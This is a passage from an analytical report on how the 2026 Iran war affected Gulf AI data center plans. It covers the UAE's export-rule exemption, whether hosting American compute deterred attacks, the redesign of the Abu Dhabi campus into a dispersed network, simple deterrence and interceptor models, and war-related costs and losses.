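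Just Security suggests that the administration also wanted to revive stalled AI investments, and that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner, through a cryptocurrency company, may have helped. The published documents do not show how much each motive mattered. But Saudi Arabia, which had also reportedly bombed Iran and promised huge investments, did not get the same treatment, so neither war support nor money was enough by itself.

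The military part of the rule may matter more for deterrence than the chips do. It lifts several restrictions on American goods and help for Emirati missiles and drones with a range of 300 km or more, which is enough to reach Iran from Abu Dhabi. Many individual parts still need authorization. The rule makes it easier for the UAE to build up its own means of retaliation, but it does not oblige the United States to retaliate.

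On 14 July a senior Commerce official told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Other Gulf governments will probably have to negotiate their own exemptions, so the firm expects them to use the UAE's exemption as a template.

### Whether compute worked as insurance

Before the war, Cook argued that American dependence on Gulf AI would protect the host states. Three separate predictions follow from his argument: the campuses would deter attacks, bring American protection, and influence Washington's decisions about the war. The evidence is better on some of these predictions than on others.

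The UAE had the largest AI project in the Gulf and was the country Iran attacked most. This doesn't prove that the project attracted the attacks. Iran's stated grievances were the American bases in the UAE and the UAE's close ties with Israel, and the country is also near enough to be an easy target. Nothing in Iran's conduct suggests that the AI deals made it hesitate, and it published lists of American technology companies as targets. Iran might still have attacked even more without the deals.

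The Abu Dhabi campus is a better case for Cook, because no one has reported a hit on it. But fear of American retaliation is only one possible reason, and a weak one, since the United States was already bombing Iran during most of the attacks. Other possible reasons are that the site was unfinished for the whole period and had air defenses nearby. If Iran valued the campus as a hostage, it also had a reason to leave it standing whether or not the United States protected it.

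The war offers no clear example of a Gulf state receiving protection because of its data centers. American crews helped defend the UAE, and Israel sent an Iron Dome system, which shoots down rockets and drones at short range. Supporters of the argument can cite this help, but American crews had already fired Patriot interceptors from Al Dhafra in 2022, three years before the AI agreements. The United States also had air defenses in Bahrain and Jordan, neither of which hosts an AI campus. Israel's alliance with the UAE against Iran better explains its help.

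The export rule is the supporters' best evidence that the relationship grew closer, but it suggests that military support led to compute access rather than the reverse. Cook expected the UAE to host compute and receive military support in return. In July the UAE instead gave military support and received easier access to compute. The Telegraph had reported in May that some American officials were encouraging the UAE to go further and seize Lavan Island, which would have had Emirati troops fighting in an American war rather than Americans fighting for the UAE.

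American decisions are the strongest evidence against Cook's argument. The United States began the war against the wishes of Gulf governments, resumed it in July because of attacks on shipping, and bombed Darkhovin even though Iran had threatened American companies in the region. Concern for the campuses may have come up in private, but no known American decision reflects it. The UAE did gain influence over export policy. Just Security argues that the UAE made no new security commitments in return and no visible concessions over its ties with China or Russia.

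The article's larger criticism is that the AI deals did not commit the United States to defending the Gulf, and that the host countries bore the consequences of an American war of choice. The first point is hard to dispute. The host countries did suffer from the war, but hosting American compute explains less of that. About eight incidents were reported between March and the end of July at sites that Amazon uses, or roughly one for every twenty attacks on non-military infrastructure that ACLED counted in the Gulf monarchies. The Gulf states would have been badly exposed even without American chips, because of their location and the American bases they host.

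The one good reply left to Cook's supporters is that the insurance depends on Washington needing Gulf compute, which it hardly did in 2026 because Stargate UAE was still unfinished. A finished 5 GW campus, full of chips that an American-owned G42 had bought, would give Washington much more to lose. The war showed that promises of future compute did not protect the hosts, but whether a large working campus would protect them remains untested.

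### How the hosts hedged

Saudi Arabia has turned to Pakistan for protection. In March Pakistan reminded Iran of the Saudi-Pakistani defense pact, and after the April ceasefire it sent 13,000 troops and fighter jets to the kingdom. Vigil Consilium's *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026) reports that more Pakistani troops left for Saudi Arabia on 28 and 29 November, but that Pakistan's army did not say how many, for what task or under which agreement. Soldiers can deter attacks in a way that a data center cannot, because killing a large number of them would put their government, which has nuclear weapons, under pressure to respond. Even so, their presence has not stopped the Houthis from firing at Saudi cities.

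Saudi Arabia has looked for help elsewhere too. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said his country had supported Saudi air defenses under an arrangement called the Mecca Alliance. On 30 November, Saudi Arabia signed a defense cooperation agreement with Qatar, which it had blockaded from 2017 to 2021. The official announcement, as reported in *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026), describes closer military cooperation but does not mention a duty to fight. Saudi Arabia also kept talking to Iran, and their foreign ministers met in Doha on 5 December.

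The UAE, by contrast, moved closer to the United States and Israel. It hedged mostly through investments. MGX increased its investment in a data center near Paris built around the French AI developer Mistral. According to Just Security, this is a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside the American and Chinese systems. Saudi Arabia's Aramco similarly invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal.

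Saudi Arabia added soldiers and air defenses from other countries, while the UAE sought more weapons from its existing partners. These choices suggest that neither government considers American compute sufficient protection.

### The situation in early December

By early December 2026 no settlement was in sight, and Trump said that Washington was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran. Projectiles struck a gas tanker in the Strait of Hormuz on 2 December and tankers off the UAE's east coast on 4 and 5 December, according to Vigil Consilium. An American F-16 also came down near the strait, but the cause is disputed. Saudi Arabia and the Houthis were attacking each other almost daily. On 6 December the Houthis hit the Al Faisaliah Tower, an office building in central Riyadh, a day after threatening it, Nandkeolyar and colleagues reported. Amazon plans to build its AI Zone in Riyadh.

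## May to December 2026: how the plans for the campuses changed

### From one campus to a network

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The story, carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), cites six people familiar with the matter, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Emirati officials had begun the review soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states.

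The officials are considering building some of the data centers underground. They may put the ones with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The new design also includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Most of the UAE is flat desert, and its mountains are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Ras Al Khaimah is much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, but solid rock gives more protection than distance against a drone that can fly 1,000 km. Power lines and cooling equipment would still be partly exposed.

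The first phase, Stargate UAE, is expected to continue where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran has attacked. The redesign therefore protects the first phase least, although it is the only part that exists and the part Iran showed in its April video.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Neither company denied the redesign. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

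### Whether the first 200 MW is running

By early December nobody had reported that the first 200 MW was operating. Khazna, the G42-backed developer building it, said in early September that it would deliver the capacity in the fourth quarter (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). In late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it as expected to operate in 2026. A 17 November press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) used similar words, and Epoch AI listed the site as under construction on 23 November. G42 could have switched on some machines without announcing it.

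OpenAI's models were already running in UAE data centers for a pilot project in which an Abu Dhabi agency uses them to check food imports against government rules, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The announcement does not name the data centers, so it is not evidence that the campus has opened.

### Humain and the other Saudi projects

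Humain says its construction is on schedule despite the war. It still plans more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia, with a target of 1.9 GW by 2030. Fattah and colleagues report that in September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost about $227 billion. The $2.5 billion would pay for 66 MW, or several times that if Humain borrowed against it. In May, Humain's executives gave few specifics about what they were building when they appeared on a prominent Saudi podcast, and some people mocked them online, according to Just Security.

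The American companies' projects in Saudi Arabia are going ahead on a smaller scale than the 2025 announcements suggested. Amazon now promises up to 50 MW in the first Saudi AI Zone by 2028. It had announced up to 150,000 chips for its Riyadh zone, and 50 MW would supply only a third of a kilowatt per chip, far too little for chips of that class, though 50 MW may be only the first stage. Microsoft planned to open an ordinary cloud region in eastern Saudi Arabia in November.

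Saudi Arabia never planned to put all its compute on one site, so it has less to redesign than the UAE. It also has far more land, and some of it is much farther from Iran. But the Houthis can reach the west and south of the country from Yemen.

### What dispersal does to an attack

An example with invented numbers shows what the UAE might gain from a network. Suppose each interceptor stops exactly one drone and the attacker knows how many interceptors protect each site. Suppose also that a site of any size can be shut down if five drones get through, because its buildings share power and cooling. The table compares one 5 GW site with five 1 GW sites.

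| Drones in the salvo | One site, 50 interceptors | Five sites, 10 interceptors each | Five sites, 50 interceptors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No loss | 2 GW lost | No loss |
| 60 | 5 GW lost | 4 GW lost | 1 GW lost |
| 90 | 5 GW lost | 5 GW lost | 1 GW lost |

If all 5 GW is on one site defended by 50 interceptors, a salvo of 60 drones destroys it. If the UAE divides the same interceptors among five sites, the attacker needs only 15 drones for each, so 60 drones shut down four sites, or 4 GW. But a salvo of 30, which the single site would have survived undamaged, would now shut down two sites, or 2 GW. To limit the loss from 60 drones to 1 GW, the UAE would need 50 interceptors at each site, or 250 in all. The extra 200 would cost about $800 million if they were Patriots, and much less if they were weapons designed to stop drones.

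The result depends heavily on the assumption that a few hits can shut down a whole site. If each hit destroyed only one 100 MW building and the rest kept running, the salvo of 60 would destroy 1 GW at the single site but 3 GW in the thinly defended network. The backup power and cooling in the new design may therefore matter as much as the dispersal.

The UAE can also make a network harder to attack by hiding where its interceptors are. Suppose it secretly put 25 at each of two sites and none at the other three. An attacker who sent 15 drones to each of four randomly chosen sites would shut down 2.4 of them on average instead of four. This works only if the launchers are mobile and the attacker can't see them from space.

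Long-range interceptors make the sites easier to defend, because one battery can protect several of them in a country as small as the UAE. They help most against ballistic missiles. Drones fly low, and ground radar often can't detect them until they are close, so each site would probably need its own defenses against them.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, describes the same choice between point defenses for each cluster and a national defense that treats data centers like hospitals or power grids. He expects the national defense to cost more, and asks whether a 50 MW site deserves the same protection as a 5 GW one. He favors dispersal, and thinks defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible" because the Gulf states had stopped about 95% of Iran's drones by early May. Amazon's experience in March suggests even this rate may be too low for data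 centers.

Spreading sites across the UAE also leaves all of them within Iran's range. Compute abroad is safer. By March, G42 had already built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

A network of sites is less suitable than a single campus for very large training runs. Developers can link distant sites by fiber, but this makes training slower and more complex. If the UAE builds the network, its sites are more likely to be used for inference, which would make them less valuable targets for both China and Iran.

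### What dispersal does to deterrence

In the attacker's rule, dispersal reduces *V*, the value of the damage from hitting any one site, which by itself should discourage an attack. But a smaller loss is also easier for Washington to overlook, so the attacker may expect less retaliation.

With the earlier invented numbers for Abu Dhabi, the attacker expected to gain 7 and lose 6 by striking the whole campus. If a single site in the network is worth a fifth as much as the campus, the gain falls to 1.4. The attacker holds off if it expects to lose 6. But if it thinks the chance of retaliation for one small site is only 0.2 and the loss from it only 5, it expects to lose 1, so it strikes. Dispersal therefore makes a limited attack more tempting, even though it reduces the chance of a disaster. If Iran believed them, Washington and Abu Dhabi could counter this by announcing that they would treat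 an attack on one site as an attack on all of them.

A network also gives Iran several sites to threaten instead of one. It could destroy one of five to show that it was serious and still have four to bargain with, so in this respect five modest sites could be more useful to Iran than a giant one.

Protection has the opposite effect, because a threat to destroy a site has little value if the attack will probably fail. Iran may have spared the campus partly to keep its threat alive, and a less valuable threat gives it less reason for restraint. Better defenses still usually help the defender. In the earlier example, the attacker gained 7 by striking and lost 8, of which 2 was the value of the threat it gave up. If better defenses halve the chance of success, the gain falls to 3.5 and the value of the threat to 1, so the attacker loses 7 by striking and has even less reason to strike. But defenses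 that deter an attack in peacetime may not deter one in wartime, when the loss from further retaliation might be only 2. The attacker would then gain 3.5 and lose 3, so it would still strike.

### Whether air defenses make a campus look military

An interceptor battery is a military objective by its nature, so Iran may lawfully attack it. A data center does not become one just by being next to the battery. But if Iran aimed at the battery and hit the data center, it could call the damage incidental, and the attack's legality would then depend largely on proportionality. Placing the launchers a few kilometers away would weaken this excuse, though short-range weapons have to stay near what they protect.

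Looking peaceful probably would not make a campus without interceptors safer. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers when they had no air defenses of their own, and it has named technology companies as targets because of their work for the American military.

The plan to house military data is a bigger problem for the campus's civilian status than the interceptors are. In April Iran could point to no evidence that anyone intended the campus for military use. According to the September report, officials may place military data in mountain sites belonging to the same project. An anonymous account of a plan under consideration is weak legal evidence, and it concerns only those sites. The plan could even strengthen the other sites' civilian status, because several lawyers have recommended physical separation. For that to work, the UAE would have to state publicly that the other sites do no military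 work and make sure that remains true.

### What the war adds to the cost

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the best public estimate of the war's economic effect. It models a 100 MW data center in each of ten countries and compares their values, defined as twelve years of cash flow plus the site's value at the end. Before the war, the UAE ranked first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. The table shows the paper's two war scenarios. Non-IT costs cover buildings, power and cooling, and the last column applies the annual premium to a $30 billion project such as Stargate UAE.

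| Scenario | Delay | Rise in non-IT costs | War insurance, share of capital cost per year | UAE value compared with US | Premium on $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher | None |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower | $150 million a year |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower | $300 million a year |

A July article in Just Security, co-written by two of the three researchers, used the short-war assumptions and concluded that returns would probably be lower in the UAE than in the United States.

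The 0.5% insurance rate in the short-war scenario looks too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage, or 5%. At that rate, insuring $30 billion would cost $1.5 billion a year, about three times what a 1 GW site would save by using Gulf electricity instead of American. Prices may have fallen since, and owners need not insure everything. But a 0.5% premium covers an insurer's expected claims only if the chance of a total loss is below one in 200 a year, which is optimistic for a site that Iran has threatened on video. Insurers have also reduced how much they will cover, so G42 might be unable to insure the full $30 billion at any price.

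The assumed delay may be too long for this project, since the partners promised before the war to deliver the first 200 MW in 2026 and were still promising it in November. In the model, a six-month delay would cost an American 100 MW site about $350 million. A site ten times as large would lose about $3.5 billion, nearly twice what it would pay in premiums over twelve years at the 0.5% rate. Iran can therefore do considerable economic harm without hitting the campus, by closing ports and frightening workers. The UAE is especially vulnerable to the loss of workers because, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites, it educated only about 15% of its AI talent, compared with more than 90% in Israel.

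Hardening a data center with walls and protection for the servers adds 5 to 7% to its cost, according to a company that sells blast-proof panels. On $30 billion, that would be $1.5 to $2.1 billion, or much less if the percentage applies only to the buildings. The estimate does not include interceptors.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the war estimates highly uncertain, and their model assumes that a data center earns the same revenue in every country. They calculate that a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to a data center's value, which would more than offset the loss in the prolonged-war scenario. The war has removed the UAE's advantage over the United States, but a developer who expects strong demand and can't get power in Texas might still reasonably build in Abu Dhabi.

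### Signs of retreat and commitment

Fattah and colleagues quote an adviser to data center operators who says that local investors in the Gulf are undeterred, but international ones are divided, and some prefer to wait. Winston Ma, an investor and professor at New York University, told them that American cloud companies would probably hedge by spreading their capacity around the world. He warned that without long-term commitments from those companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". The campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, but this is weak evidence of the war's effect because OpenAI has also dropped the name from newer projects elsewhere.

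CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* questions how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment to data centers under missile and drone threat, and predicts that some foreign executives and engineers will leave. It reports that advisers to Gulf governments are asking whether alignment with Washington brought the danger it was supposed to prevent. The article still predicts that these governments will keep investing in technology projects while seeking more independence from American decisions. Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, told The Next Web that the conflict had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf" and that future data centers would probably cost more and take longer.

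Soliman thinks the case for building in the Gulf still holds because the region has state investors willing to wait for returns, cheap energy and a good location. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under decades of Chinese threats. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because China has not bombed Taiwan's factories and other manufacturers cannot easily replace their chips, whereas an American company can run the same AI model in another country.

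His argument about location is also weaker than it appears. A request from South Asia makes the round trip to the Gulf in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 for the American East Coast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that such delays hardly matter for most present uses of AI, though they may matter for robots or live translation. Where they do matter, a data center in India would be closer to Indian users and less exposed to Iran. His argument about capital is the strongest of the three. During the war, Brookfield, a large North American investor, confirmed its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and in July MGX in Abu Dhabi raised $49 billion for AI deals.

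On 2 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who watched the signing of four agreements with the company. The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models throughout its operations, the investment fund Mubadala will use them to analyze investments, and the government will use them to apply its regulations. The fourth is a five-year agreement with Inception42, part of G42, to promote AI in government, business and education. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were meanwhile discussing whether to join a $20 to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

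These agreements are real commitments to sell AI in the UAE, but they don't commit anyone to building more of the campus. They matter for deterrence because they change who depends on the compute. If the first buildings mainly serve ADNOC and Emirati ministries, Abu Dhabi will depend on them more than Washington does, and an attack on them would give the United States less reason to fight. OpenAI's need for Gulf money may give the UAE more influence with the company than the campus does.

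### Who bears the loss

If Iran destroyed Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi would probably bear most of the financial loss. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, G42 leads the group building and investing in the campus. It probably also owns the chips. Soliman explains that in many such agreements the Gulf states provide the capital to reduce the American companies' risk. Many ordinary commercial insurance policies exclude war, so insurers would pay only under any special war cover G42 had bought. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage more than $1.5 trillion and could survive a loss of $30 billion, which is less than 2% of that.

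The interruption would also be expensive. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a full 100 MW data center brings in almost $200 million in revenue a month, so a finished gigawatt of capacity would forgo about $2 billion a month until someone replaced it. How the companies would divide that loss depends on contracts they have not published. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon invested in its own Gulf regions, and it and its insurers bear most of the cost of rebuilding them.

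Because most of the money at risk is Emirati, Iran would gain little leverage over Washington by threatening the campus. It would gain more if G42 came under American ownership, because Americans would then bear most of the loss.
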